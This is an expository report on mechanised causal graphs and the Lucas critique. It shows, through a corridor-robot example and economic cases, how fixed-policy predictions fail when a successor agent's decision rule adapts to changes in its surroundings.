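# Mechanised causal graphs and successors whose decision rules adapt to interventions

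## The question and the causal models it is asked in

A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow runs from each cause to whatever it directly affects. Statisticians, epidemiologists and computer scientists use these graphs to work out what would happen if someone changed part of a system. A mechanised causal graph extends this to systems that contain agents. It adds a variable for each agent's way of choosing, so that a change in the agent's surroundings can alter how it chooses. This matters to anyone who has to judge a *successor*, a later agent that an earlier one builds, trains or leaves behind. The earlier agent, the *predecessor*, may be a person, a company or a machine. It acts first and wants to know what the successor will do.

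Suppose a designer trains a small robot to fetch a parcel and puts it in the middle square of a three-square corridor. The robot can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slides in the direction it didn't choose. The parcel is in the right-hand square nine times in ten and in the left-hand square otherwise. The robot scores 1 for reaching the parcel and 0 for missing it, and it has learned to go right. This layout comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), where the agent is a mouse and the prize is cheese. The designer is now considering keeping the parcel mostly on the left, and uses a causal model of the corridor to predict which way the robot will then go.

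The standard calculation gives "right" because it changes the parcel's position and leaves the rest of the model as it was, including the robot's decision rule. This is correct if the robot never finds out about the move, but if it does find out and is competent at fetching parcels, it will go left.

### Causal models and interventions

A *conditional distribution* gives the probability of each value of one variable for every combination of values of some others. In the corridor, the robot ends up on the right with probability 0.75 if it chose right and 0.25 if it chose left. A *Bayesian network* is a graph without directed loops, together with one conditional distribution for each variable given its parents, the parents being the variables with arrows into it. Write D for the robot's choice, X for where it ends up and U for its score. The corridor is then the network D → X → U, and multiplying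 the three distributions gives the probability of any complete course of events:

P(d, x, u) = P(d) · P(x | d) · P(u | x)

A robot that always chooses right has a probability of 1 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 of choosing right, landing on the right and finding the parcel there. For variables V₁ to Vₙ, with paᵢ standing for the values of Vᵢ's parents, the general form is

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

This product is the *factorisation* of the joint distribution. By itself it describes only which values tend to occur together. A network with an arrow from a garden sprinkler to the greenness of the grass next day fits the same records as one with the arrow reversed, since P(s)P(g | s) and P(g)P(s | g) are the same joint distribution, but only the first correctly predicts the effect of turning on the sprinkler. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, who use this example in an introductory post for the Causal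 Incentives Working Group, point out that the joint distribution alone does not show which factor an intervention should change. A *causal Bayesian network* is a Bayesian network whose arrows do show this. Sprinkler → grass is a causal network because turning on the sprinkler changes the grass, while painting the grass green does not affect the sprinkler.

The *do-operator*, the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks the difference between seeing a value and imposing it. The expression do(Y = y) means that someone from outside the system sets Y to y. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate it with a job-training programme. Education and motivation (L) affect both whether people enrol (A) and whether they later find work (Y), and enrolment affects finding work too. The joint distribution is

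P(l, a, y) = P(l) · P(a | l) · P(y | a, l)

Now suppose officials assign the places, so that A takes the value a for everyone:

P(l, y | do(A = a)) = P(l) · P(y | a, l)

Assigning people to the programme removes the factor P(a | l), which described how they chose whether to enrol. Only observing that someone enrolled means conditioning on A = a, which gives P(l | a) · P(y | a, l). The first factor still reflects that motivated people enrol more often, so a naive comparison of enrolled and unenrolled people would attribute some of the effect of motivation to the programme.

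In general, do(Y = y) strikes out the factor for Y and puts the value y wherever Y appears as a parent in the factors that remain:

P(v | do(Y = y)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), taken over every variable except Y

The formula applies to values v that agree with Y = y; all other values get probability zero. James Robins published a version of it in 1986 and others rediscovered it independently, so it has several names (the g-formula, the manipulation theorem, the truncated factorisation).

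Setting a variable to a constant is a *hard* intervention, and on the graph it cuts every arrow into that variable. A *soft* intervention replaces the variable's conditional distribution with a different one, which may still depend on the parents. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) has a pair of examples from biology: knocking a gene out completely is a hard intervention and silencing it is a soft one. The definition in Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, is a little wider, since it also lets the new distribution depend on different parents from the old. Moving the parcel is a soft intervention on U. The robot's score still depends on where it ends up, but the right-hand square now pays off one time in ten where it used to pay off nine. With P* for the new distribution, the calculation becomes

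P(d, x, u) = P(d) · P(x | d) · P*(u | x)

This literature also uses *structural causal models* throughout, which replace each conditional distribution with a deterministic function and move all the chance into background variables. In the corridor, X equals D unless the robot slips, in which case X is the opposite of D. Slipping is a background variable with probability 0.25. An intervention replaces one function with another, which is a constant if the intervention is hard. The extra detail makes it possible to answer questions about what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose the sprinkler runs only on dry days, and the grass turns green only if it rains or the sprinkler runs. Someone who finds the sprinkler on can infer that the day is dry, and so that the grass would not have turned green without the sprinkler. Predicting what a successor will do after a change requires only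 interventions, for which a causal Bayesian network is usually enough.

### What the calculation holds fixed

All of these formulas change the factors for the intervened variables and leave the others unchanged. That is an assumption about the world, which the algebra does not justify. It is called autonomy, modularity or *invariance*. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, defines structural equations so that each function stays the same when the form of another changes. The assumption is clearly reasonable for a great many systems. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) observes that turning on a hose wets the ground but does not affect how rain wets it. Similarly, the law relating altitude to air temperature does not vary with how mountainous a country is.

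Causal graphs would be of little use without invariance, since any intervention might change the whole model. But invariance can fail. In a medical example from Wang and colleagues, treating patients may change how they behave or report their symptoms in ways the model leaves out. The function that determines the outcome then differs from the one the analyst estimated.

In the corridor, the doubtful factor is P(d), the robot's tendency to go right. The formula treats it the same way as P(x | d), which describes the ice. The ice does not depend on the parcel, but the robot went right because the parcel was usually there, and the designer is proposing to remove that reason. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. On that definition, invariance is most suspect where a model contains an agent.

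A *fixed-policy model* keeps the successor's decision rule unchanged under every intervention elsewhere. The predecessor's question is whether changing one part of the successor's surroundings will also change the factor that describes the successor's choice and, if so, what will replace that factor.

### Actions, decision rules and best responses

Answering that question requires a model that shows which variables an agent chooses and for what purpose. An *influence diagram* does this with three kinds of node. *Chance nodes*, such as the robot's final position, are ordinary variables with conditional distributions. *Decision nodes* are variables whose values an agent picks, and *utility nodes* are the quantities it tries to make large. *Agent Incentives* (2021) defines a version in which all arrows represent causal influence, utility nodes have no children, and an arrow from a variable into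 a decision node means that the agent sees the variable before it chooses. Labelling D a decision node and U a utility node turns the corridor model into an influence diagram.

The important difference from a Bayesian network is that the decision node has no distribution until the agent supplies one. The agent does this by choosing a *decision rule*, a function or distribution that gives its action for each thing it might observe at that decision. An agent's *policy* is the set of all its decision rules. The robot observes nothing and decides once, so its decision rule and its policy are nearly the same.

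Actions are easy to confuse with decision rules. In the sprinkler post, Mr Jones checks whether it is raining before deciding whether to run his sprinkler. "On" is an action, while "on when it is dry, off when it rains" is a decision rule. A neighbour who sees the sprinkler running has learned the action but cannot tell this rule from "always on". An intervention can likewise change a single action or lead to a different rule. If the neighbour opens the tap one wet morning, he overrides one action but leaves Mr Jones's rule unchanged. If somebody does something to the grass and tells Mr Jones before he decides, he may pick a different rule.

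Once every decision has a rule, the diagram is a causal Bayesian network again and the factorisation applies, with the decision rules taking the places of the missing factors. An agent's *expected utility* under a policy is the average of its total utility, weighted by the probabilities that the network gives. For a robot that always goes right it is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

where the second term covers the lucky slips, in which the robot slides left and finds the parcel there. Always going left gives 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. So with the parcel mostly on the right, going right is the better policy, and no mixture of the two does better.

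With several agents, each one's expected utility depends on what the others do. A *causal game* is the influence diagram for that situation: every agent has its own decision and utility nodes. Agent i's policy πᵢ is a *best response* to the other agents' policies π₋ᵢ if no alternative would serve it better while theirs stay put:

EUᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ EUᵢ(π′, π₋ᵢ) for every policy π′ open to agent i

There can be more than one optimal decision rule. If the grass turns green on rainy days whatever Mr Jones does, then "on when dry, off when wet" and "always on" are equally good, and we can't tell from his goal which he will follow.

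Hammond and colleagues use a hiring example to show how much a best response can depend on another agent's decision rule. A worker, who is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system, a successor in this report's sense, sees the worker's education but not whether the worker is hard-working. The firm's payoff is 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one, −1 for rejecting a hard worker and 0 for rejecting a lazy one.

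If no worker ever goes to university, an applicant's lack of a degree carries no information. Hiring is then worth ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = 0.5 on average and rejecting is worth −0.5, so the system should hire. If hard workers go and lazy ones don't, an applicant without a degree is certainly lazy. Hiring is then worth −2, so the system should reject. The payoffs and the observation are the same in both cases, and only the worker's decision rule differs. The hiring system never observes that rule directly, and an ordinary influence diagram has no node for it.

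### Where mechanised graphs came from, and why successors need them

The mechanised treatment gives the decision rule its own node. It came out of work at DeepMind, the University of Oxford and Imperial College London in 2022 and 2023, chiefly two papers, one by Kenton and colleagues and one by Hammond and colleagues. It combines older ideas. In 2003, Daphne Koller and Brian Milch worked out, for games in graph form, when one decision rule matters to the choice of another. In 2002, the statistician A. P. Dawid drew causal diagrams in which each variable had an extra parent standing for the parameters of its distribution. Dawid acknowledged that these extra parents might be linked to one another but did not pursue the idea, and the later work adds those links.

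Both papers are about agents of any kind, but the problem is sharper for successors because of why people build them. If a designer could list every condition the robot would meet and the right action in each, a lookup table would be enough. No such list is available, so the designer builds a successor that is meant to choose suitable actions in conditions its predecessor never considered. A fixed-policy model leaves out that ability whenever the predecessor asks about a change.

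Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of advanced AI, had taken a different approach to the same difficulty. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper on how an agent should reason about more intelligent versions of itself. The paper's starting point is that an agent able to predict such a successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so the reasoning has to be abstract. The wiki entry *Vingean reflection* gives the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but the way it searched through possible games gave them good grounds to believe it was trying to win. The successor can also be the agent's own future self, which MIRI's *Robust Delegation* treats as part of the environment, not deeply different from a successor the agent builds.

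The corridor robot is simple enough that its designer can compute the best response outright. A predecessor can't do this for a successor like Deep Blue, but often it doesn't need the successor's exact decision rule. To know that a prediction of "right" is unsafe, the designer needs to know only that the robot's rule depends on where the parcel usually is. An arrow in a graph can record that dependence even if nobody has worked out the rule.

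## Checking whether a fixed policy gives the wrong answer

A fixed-policy model may be wrong about one change to a successor's surroundings and exactly right about another. In the corridor, a designer can work out which changes the model gets right, because the robot has two directions to choose from and only two numbers affect which is better. Kenton and colleagues call them p, the probability that the robot ends up where it steered, and q, the probability that the parcel is on the right. At the start, p = 0.75 and q = 0.9.

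Writing S for the robot's chance of success, lucky slips included:

S(right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

S(left) = (1 − p)q + p(1 − q)

With the starting numbers these come to the 70% and 30% found earlier, so the robot steers right.

### Moving the parcel

Suppose the designer keeps the parcel mostly on the left, so that q = 0.1. In a fixed-policy model, the robot keeps steering right, and its success rate falls to 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3. A robot that adapts will steer left and succeed at a rate of 0.7, as before. It can adapt only if it learns of the change before it settles its policy. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) allows this condition to differ between agents and between interventions.

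If a fixed-policy model gives the wrong estimate of how well a lone optimising successor will do at its own goal, the estimate is always too low. The successor could have kept its old decision rule, so the best rule after the change can't do worse than the old one. This guarantee doesn't hold with several agents, because one agent's new rule may leave another worse off.

How much the designer loses from the error depends on what the designer wants. The payoffs below are invented, since the mouse in Kenton and colleagues' paper has no designer. In this example, the robot's charging point is in the right-hand square, and the designer gains 1 whenever the robot ends up there, with or without the parcel. Moving the parcel adds another 0.2, because the shelf on the left is cheaper to fill.

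If the designer leaves the parcel where it is, the robot steers right and ends up there three times in four, which is worth 0.75. On the fixed-policy calculation, moving the parcel doesn't affect where the robot goes, so the move is worth 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.95 and the designer should make it. But if the robot adapts, it ends up on the right only when it slips. The move is then worth 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45, and the designer should leave the parcel alone. The robot's change of direction lowers the value by 0.5, so the move is worthwhile only if the saving on the shelf is more than 0.5, whereas on the fixed-policy calculation any saving is enough.

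Adaptation can also make a change good when it looks bad under a fixed policy. Suppose the designer gains 1 for each parcel the robot fetches, doesn't care where it ends up, and gains the same 0.2 for using the cheaper shelf. Not moving the parcel is worth 0.7. Moving it appears to be worth only 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 if we hold the robot's policy fixed, but is actually worth 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 because the robot adapts. So the designer can't account for adaptation just by being more pessimistic about every change.

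### How far the parcel can move

Subtracting one success rate from the other gives a compact test:

S(right) − S(left) = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The robot should steer right if this is positive and left if it is negative. So right is better when p and q are both above one half or both below it, and left is better when one is above and the other below. If either is exactly one half, the two directions are equally good. Kenton and colleagues state the same rule for their mouse.

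With p at 0.75, the best direction changes only when q passes 0.5. If the designer moved the parcel from q = 0.9 to q = 0.6, the robot would therefore keep the same decision rule, even if it knew about the change. It would succeed less often (55% of the time), but the fixed-policy model predicts exactly that figure.

| Chance the parcel is on the right (q) | Best direction | Success, fixed policy | Success, robot adapts | Ends on the right, fixed policy | Ends on the right, robot adapts |
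|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | right | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.49 | left | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | left | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In the row for q = 0.49, just past the switching point, the robot gains almost nothing by changing direction. The fixed-policy model is off by only one percentage point on the robot's success, but by fifty points on where the robot ends up. A designer who checks only whether the successor still performs well could miss this error, because a successor may be nearly indifferent between two actions that matter a great deal to someone else.

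Near the switching point, a small mistake about q also matters. The robot acts on its own estimate of where the parcel tends to be, which may not match the designer's, so it could turn left at a true q of 0.52 or keep going right at 0.48. At exactly 0.5, its goal gives no basis for predicting either direction. The fixed-policy prediction is much safer at q = 0.8 than at q = 0.55, even though it would be correct at both if the robot knew q exactly.

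The same test applies to changes to the floor. More ice, which lowers p to 0.6, makes the robot less reliable, but steering right is still better. If a repair crosses the wires to the wheels, so that p = 0.25, the robot usually goes the opposite way from where it steers. With the parcel back at q = 0.9, a robot that adapts will steer left to go right. It will end up on the right three times in four, as it did before the repair, but the fixed-policy model predicts one time in four.

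Crossing the wires or moving the parcel to q = 0.1 would each reverse the robot's rule if done alone. Doing both makes both factors in the test negative, so their product is positive and the original rule, steering right, is still best. A designer planning several changes has to check their combined effect, since checking each change separately would give the wrong answer here.

### Autonomy

Economists met this problem decades before anyone trained robots, because the people in an economic model also choose with their surroundings in mind. Trygve Haavelmo gave an early general account of it in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws* (1944). He imagines someone testing a car on a flat, dry road and recording the top speed at each throttle position. The resulting curve could be very accurate, and good enough for driving the car at a chosen speed. But the tester would learn nothing from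 it about how the car works, and a change in any working part might make the curve useless.

Haavelmo said that the curve lacks *autonomy*, a term he took from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch. The laws of friction and thermodynamics are highly autonomous with respect to the car, because they describe how some parts behave whatever happens in the others. To make the idea precise, Haavelmo considered all the structures that an economy might conceivably have. A relation is more autonomous if it holds in more of them.

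His definition also applies to the corridor. Suppose the possible structures are all pairs of values for p and q between 0 and 1, all equally likely. "The robot steers right" is the better rule in half of them. "The robot steers in whichever direction is more likely to reach the parcel" holds in all of them, provided the robot is competent and well informed. The designer who watched the robot in training observed the narrower regularity, and could have seen it hold in every trial.

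A perfect record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Haavelmo distinguished a relation's autonomy, which concerns changes that might occur, from its persistence, which depends on the changes that do occur. If the parcel was on the right nine times in ten throughout training, the record does not show what the robot would do if that arrangement changed.

He also showed how badly a persistent relation can mislead. In a simple model of banking, prices rise when banks lend more than they take in as deposits, which they do when they hold the interest rate below a certain normal level. Raising the rate therefore restrains prices. Now suppose that for some years, whenever lending exceeds deposits, the banks start raising the rate to protect their liquidity. During those years the interest rate and the price level rise together. A statistician could fit an equation to the records that makes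 the two proportional, and someone who used it to set interest rates would expect higher rates to push prices up.

The equation holds only as long as the banks keep their habit, and a new interest policy would replace that habit. An economist can't tell this from the equation's form and needs to know something about banks, because, as Haavelmo pointed out, a model with different assumptions could produce an equation of the same form that would still hold after the change.

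Haavelmo's model assumes that households and firms save and borrow by the same equations whatever the banks do, and he stated this assumption. A later and better-known criticism targeted assumptions of this kind.

### The Lucas critique

By the 1970s economists were using large statistical models to advise governments. Robert Lucas described their common form in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976):

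yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here y is the state of the economy, x is what the government does, ε is random disturbance and θ is a list of numbers estimated from past data. Economists compared two policies by putting a different series for x into the equation for each one and keeping θ fixed. But θ summarises how households and firms respond to their circumstances, and their best responses depend on what they expect the government to do. Lucas concluded that a change of policy would systematically change θ, so the comparison was invalid however well the model had forecast in the past. This argument is now called the *Lucas critique*.

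One of his cases was a tax credit for investment. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much various tax changes would increase spending on equipment, assuming every change was permanent. But a credit meant to lift the economy out of a recession is temporary, and its purpose is to get firms to buy equipment sooner.

The difference is easiest to see for a firm that buys a machine this year and values what is left of it next year. The machine costs 1, and the credit takes c off the price. Lucas used a capital cost of 14% a year and wear of 15% a year. In next year's money, the credit saves the firm 1.14c on the purchase. If the credit is permanent, the machine will also be worth 0.85c less next year, because anyone buying a new one will get the credit too. The net saving is then 0.29c.

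Suppose instead that each credit lasts one year, with an average of five years between credits. A firm that buys while the credit is on keeps the full 1.14c, since the price goes back up afterwards. A firm that buys while it is off runs a one-in-five risk that a new credit will reduce the machine's value next year, which costs the firm 0.17c on average. Switching the credit on therefore improves the terms of buying by 1.14c + 0.17c = 1.31c. In Lucas's model, investment responds in proportion, so the true effect is about 4.5 times what the permanent-credit calculation would give. For a credit that nearly always lapses after a year and nearly always returns a year later, the ratio is about 7.

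Lucas acknowledged that these ratios depend on firms adjusting fully within a year, and that a more realistic delay would probably make the figure of 4.5 somewhat smaller. The robot in the corridor reverses its action, whereas the firms do more of what the older method already predicted. A predecessor could therefore predict the direction of a successor's response correctly and still misjudge its size several-fold.

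Lucas's remedy was to describe a policy as a rule with parameters λ and replace the fixed θ with a function θ(λ). The economist then has to estimate how behaviour depends on the policy rule. Lucas thought this was feasible for rules that the public understands, but close to hopeless for a series of unannounced decisions, because nobody could say how people would interpret them. Here θ corresponds to a successor's decision rule, and λ belongs to another mechanism that can change that rule.

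### Changes too small to alter behaviour

The older models are useful for advice only when a policy change doesn't alter behaviour enough to matter. Central banks went on using them, and Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, worked out when that is reasonable. In their model, money supply growth follows one of two regimes, and the public can't see which. People start out confident that the low-growth regime is in force and revise that belief as they observe that growth.

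This lets Leeper and Zha split the effect of an intervention in two. The *direct effect* is what would happen if nobody's beliefs about the regime changed, which is the fixed-policy prediction. The *expectations-formation effect* is everything that happens because people revise their beliefs about the regime and therefore change their decision rules. They call an intervention *modest* if its direct effects stay well within the normal variation for the current regime, and they use about two standard deviations as the warning level.

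Their simulations compared two ways of delivering the same total monetary expansion when the regimes were far apart, with money growing at about 3% a year in one and 13% in the other. A shock of two-thirds of a standard deviation every month for four years gradually reduced people's confidence that they were in the low-growth regime from 98% to 4%. By the end, the resulting change in behaviour had cancelled out the direct boost to output. When the monthly shock was twelve times as large but lasted only four months, people changed their beliefs at once, then reverted when it stopped. After four years, its effect on output through beliefs was slight. A small, sustained intervention may therefore cause larger errors in a fixed-policy forecast than a large, brief one, although the large one does disturb behaviour in the short run.

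The effect through beliefs also depended on how far apart the regimes were. When Leeper and Zha moved them closer together, to 6.4% and 9.4%, the four-year programme raised prices by 19% but had almost no effect through beliefs. Similarly, moving the parcel from 0.9 to 0.6 has substantial consequences but hardly changes the decision rules.

They also applied the test to choices the Federal Reserve had faced. In September 1990 its main interest rate was 8.20%. Holding it there for four years would have had direct effects on output about seven standard deviations from normal, so a forecast that assumed unchanged behaviour would have been of little use. Raising the rate to 8.70% in October and 8.95% for the following three months would have been modest by comparison, with no effect above 1.5 standard deviations. In the model, this still raised the chance of a recession in 1991 to 53%, from 27%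 on the path the bank actually took.

A predecessor could borrow the idea, but the test needs a history of normal variation, which a newly built successor doesn't have. It also assumes that people firmly believe in the current regime. Leeper and Zha note that when this belief is weak, an intervention can pass the test as modest and still change behaviour substantially. In the corridor, a robot that already suspects the parcel is moving might turn left after very little further evidence.

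Economists have also looked for evidence of the Lucas critique in historical data, with mixed results. American monetary policy appears to have changed in the late twentieth century, yet statistical tests often found no break in models that ignored the change. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, reconciled the two findings. The policy shifts were moderate, and in plausible models of forward-looking behaviour, shifts of that size barely change the relations that the tests examine. On this account, the critique is correct, but the policy shifts were too small for the tests to reliably detect its effect.

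Another possibility is that the tests were too weak. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, built a model economy in which the critique was quantitatively important, then applied a standard test of whether an estimated relation survives a change in the way policy is made. The test failed to detect the problem in samples of realistic size. Surico and Lubik (2010), in *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models*, simulated a policy shift as large as the historical one. The shift changed both the coefficients of a simple backward-looking model and the size of its random errors. Once they allowed for the changing errors, they found that the critique mattered in practice.

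The simulations by Lindé and by Surico and Lubik make it hard to take much reassurance from the earlier failures to find a break, because the tests could have missed a real change in behaviour. If Rudebusch is right, any reassurance covers only policy shifts of the size seen in the past. A predecessor proposing a much larger shift is like the designer who moves the parcel to q = 0.1 based on trials at 0.8.

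Modelling the agents' goals explicitly doesn't solve the problem either if the model of the agents is wrong. Hurtado, an economist at the Banco de España, asked how a modern model, built from the optimising choices of households and firms, would have performed in the 1970s. Its parameters would have drifted after the monetary expansion early in that decade, including supposedly basic ones such as people's willingness to work more for higher pay. It would have behaved much like the older models it was meant to improve on. A predecessor makes the equivalent mistake if it replaces "the robot steers right" with "the robot goes where the parcel is likely to be" when the robot learned something else, perhaps to go wherever the light is brighter.

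### Independent causal mechanisms

Machine-learning researchers have turned invariance into a working principle, under the name *independent causal mechanisms*. A mechanism here is whatever fixes how one variable depends on its causes, such as the ice in the corridor or the habit of placing the parcel on the right. As Kenton and colleagues set it out, the principle has two clauses:

1. Changing the mechanism for one variable does not change the mechanism for any other.
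2. Knowing the mechanism for one variable gives no information about the mechanism for any other.

Researchers use the principle to infer the direction of cause and effect from data and to train systems that cope with new conditions. Kenton and colleagues credit it with helping to find the first exoplanet with water in its atmosphere. It suits physical laws, such as the one relating altitude to temperature.

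Kenton and colleagues argue that when a system contains an agent, it fails for the agent's decision rule and for any mechanism that is *strategically relevant* to that rule, meaning that the agent's best rule can depend on that mechanism. A test on the graph can establish relevance without calculating payoffs. These cases cover every mechanism in the corridor, because the robot's rule is a decision rule and both the ice and the placing of the parcel are relevant to it.

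The clause about change fails because setting the parcel's q to 0.1 makes the robot steer the other way. It fails in only one direction, because forcing the robot to steer left doesn't affect the parcel or the ice. The clause about knowledge fails in both directions. Someone who knows p and q can predict which way a competent robot will steer. Someone who knows that p is 0.75 and sees the robot consistently steer right can infer that the parcel is on the right at least half the time, without having seen a parcel.

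The ice and the parcel are ordinarily independent, but an observer who sees how the robot steers can learn about one from the other. If the robot steers right, p and q are either both at least one half or both at most one half. An observer who then discovers that the wheels are cross-wired, so that p is 0.25, should conclude that the parcel is mostly on the left. Without having watched the robot, the observer would have learned nothing about the parcel from the wheels.

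A change to a strategically relevant mechanism can change the best rule, but many such changes, including the move to q = 0.6, leave it the same. A fixed-policy calculation can therefore still be right when the principle fails. To rely on one, though, the predecessor needs a reason specific to the change, such as the calculation with p and q or some evidence that the change is modest.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that methods based on the principle are reliable only where no agent helped produce the data. They expect problems with sociological data, for example, and with data that a reinforcement-learning system (one that learns by trial and reward) generates during its training. But they hope experiments can identify which mechanisms depend on one another, so that researchers can still treat the rest as independent.

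## Drawing the successor's decision rule as a node

The graph D → X → U cannot show that the robot steers right because the parcel is usually there. Arrows can only join variables, and the probabilities p and q and the rule "steer right" are settings of the model's conditional distributions. A mechanised model turns each of these settings into a variable.

### The corridor with its mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues define a *mechanised structural causal model* as a structural causal model with equal numbers of *object-level variables* and *mechanism variables*. The object-level variables are the ordinary ones, such as the robot's position. Each has exactly one mechanism variable as a parent, and the value of that mechanism variable determines how the object-level variable depends on its object-level parents. Arrows may form loops among the mechanism variables but not among the object-level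 variables.

A tilde marks a mechanism, so the corridor now has six variables. D̃ is the robot's decision rule, X̃ is the behaviour of the ice (the value of p) and Ũ is the placing of the parcel (the value of q). To draw the graph, write D, X and U in a row with each one's mechanism above it, then add these arrows:

| Kind of edge | What it joins | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Object-level edge | two object-level variables | D → X, X → U |
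| Functional edge | a mechanism and the variable it governs | D̃ → D, X̃ → X, Ũ → U |
| Mechanism edge | two mechanisms | X̃ → D̃, Ũ → D̃ |

The definition doesn't allow an arrow from an object-level variable into a mechanism, so a slip on one particular trial can't change the robot's rule. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues draw the same structure for Mr Jones and his sprinkler. The way his grass responds to water has an arrow into his watering policy, because he might water less if he had a hardier kind of grass. The greenness of the grass on a given day has no arrow into the policy.

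A mechanism's value describes a whole series of trials, so the mechanism edges can run against the direction of D → X → U without implying that the parcel affects a choice made before the robot reaches it. Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining that someone puts the robot in the corridor again and again, and that it learns only from earlier trials. Ũ is then how often the parcel turns up on the right over the series, and D̃ is the rule the robot settles into.

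Given the mechanisms, the object-level variables follow the usual factorisation:

P(d, x, u | d̃, x̃, ũ) = P(d | d̃) · P(x | d, x̃) · P(u | x, ũ)

The addition is a second equation, which gives the robot's rule as a function of the other mechanisms:

d̃ = r(x̃, ũ)

For a competent robot, the sign of (2p − 1)(2q − 1) determines r, as in the earlier test. A fixed-policy model is the special case in which r is constant and D̃ has no incoming arrows.

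When p or q is exactly one half, the robot's goal doesn't determine r. Hammond and colleagues allow for this by replacing the function with a *rationality relation*, which may permit several rules for the same circumstances. The relation can also describe agents that don't optimise perfectly, such as one that accepts any rule within some margin of the best, or one that always acts at random. Kenton and colleagues instead keep a function by assuming that an agent has a fixed order of preference among equally good rules. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) also uses functions rather than relations.

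Keeping decision rules on their own level prevents a drawing mistake that has caused confusion. In 2021, Langlois and Everitt modelled learning systems whose actions a human may override, and drew the system's policy as an ordinary decision node with an arrow from the override. A reader could think the system sees, before it acts, whether the human will step in. In the mechanised version by Kenton and colleagues, the arrow runs from the mechanism of overriding to the system's decision rule. The rule can reflect how the human tends to intervene, but the system can't observe a particular intervention in advance.

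### Parameter variables and regime indicators

Causal graphs included extra parents of this kind before they included arrows between them. Besides the parameter variables of 2002, Dawid has long used a simpler device, the *regime indicator*, which is explained in *What Is a Causal Graph?* (Dawid, 2024). In the job-training example, enrolment A would get an extra parent F. When F is "idle", people enrol as they choose. When F has the value a, someone from outside has set A to a. F therefore records how A got its value. It has no probability distribution, since it stands for a choice made outside the system.

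A regime indicator has no parents either, and neither did Dawid's parameter variables. This suits the ice but not the robot's decision rule.

The arrows came from work on solving games. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, wanted to break a large game into small pieces that a computer could solve in turn. The journal version followed in 2003. To find the best rule for one decision, an agent usually needs to know some of the other decision rules but not all of them. Koller and Milch recorded these needs in a separate diagram, the *relevance graph*, whose only nodes are decisions. (In the 2001 paper its arrows point from the decision that needs the information to the one that supplies it, the opposite of the convention here.)

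Hammond and colleagues combined the two lines of work in one graph, with arrows into each decision rule from every mechanism relevant to it. Some of these mechanisms are not decision rules, such as those for the ice and the placing of the parcel. Koller and Milch's relevance graph leaves out mechanisms of this kind. A modeller can use the combined graph to trace a change in one mechanism through the successor's decision rule to its action and the results.

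### The test for an arrow

Koller and Milch devised a test that finds the arrows without calculating payoffs. It needs only the object-level graph, including what the successor observes and which variables are its utilities.

The test relies on a fact about optimal choice. When a successor has observed pa, its best action is the d that maximises

Σᵤ u · P(u | d, pa)

where u is the total of its utilities downstream of the decision. Utilities elsewhere in the graph don't count, because its action can't change them. So a mechanism can matter to the best rule only if changing it could change P(u | d, pa). To find out whether the mechanism of some variable V could do this:

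1. Add a dummy parent V̂ with a single arrow into V. It stands for a possible change to V's mechanism.
2. Treat as known the successor's action D and everything it observes before choosing.
3. Check whether V̂ is *d-connected*, given those known variables, to any of the successor's utilities downstream of D. If it is, draw the arrow Ṽ → D̃.

A variable that passes is *s-reachable* from D. Two variables are d-connected if at least one path between them is open. A path may follow arrows forwards or backwards, and whether it is open depends on the variables along the way:

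- In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), knowing B blocks the path.
- In a *collider* (A → B ← C), the path is blocked unless we know B or one of B's descendants.

In the corridor's chain, once we know where the robot ended up, we can learn nothing more about whether it found the parcel from which way it steered. The corridor also has a collider, X̃ → D̃ ← Ũ, so an observer who knows how the robot steers can learn about the parcel from the ice.

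For the ice, the dummy parent gives the path X̂ → X → U. The path is open because we know D but not X, so the ice gets an arrow into the robot's rule. The placing of the parcel also gets one, since Û leads directly into U.

The designer's payoff W from the charging point, which depends on where the robot ends up, is an example of a variable that fails. The only path is Ŵ → W ← X → U, and it is blocked because W is a collider with no descendants and we don't know its value. If the designer came to value the right-hand square twice as much, the robot's best rule would stay the same. Changing the robot's scoring to match would change Ũ, which does have an arrow to the robot's rule.

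### What the successor observes

So far the robot has moved without seeing the parcel. To model a robot that can see it, we give the parcel's position its own variable L, with an arrow into U. The probability q now belongs to L̃, and Ũ is only the scoring rule. If the robot sees the parcel before it moves, L is one of the known variables, so the path L̂ → L → U is blocked and L̃ needs no arrow into D̃.

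A robot that steers towards a parcel it can see uses the same rule wherever the parcel tends to be. Moving the parcel changes the robot's actions, but a fixed-policy model still predicts them correctly because the rule already covers both positions. A designer who can choose what the successor observes can therefore make the effects of some changes easier to predict.

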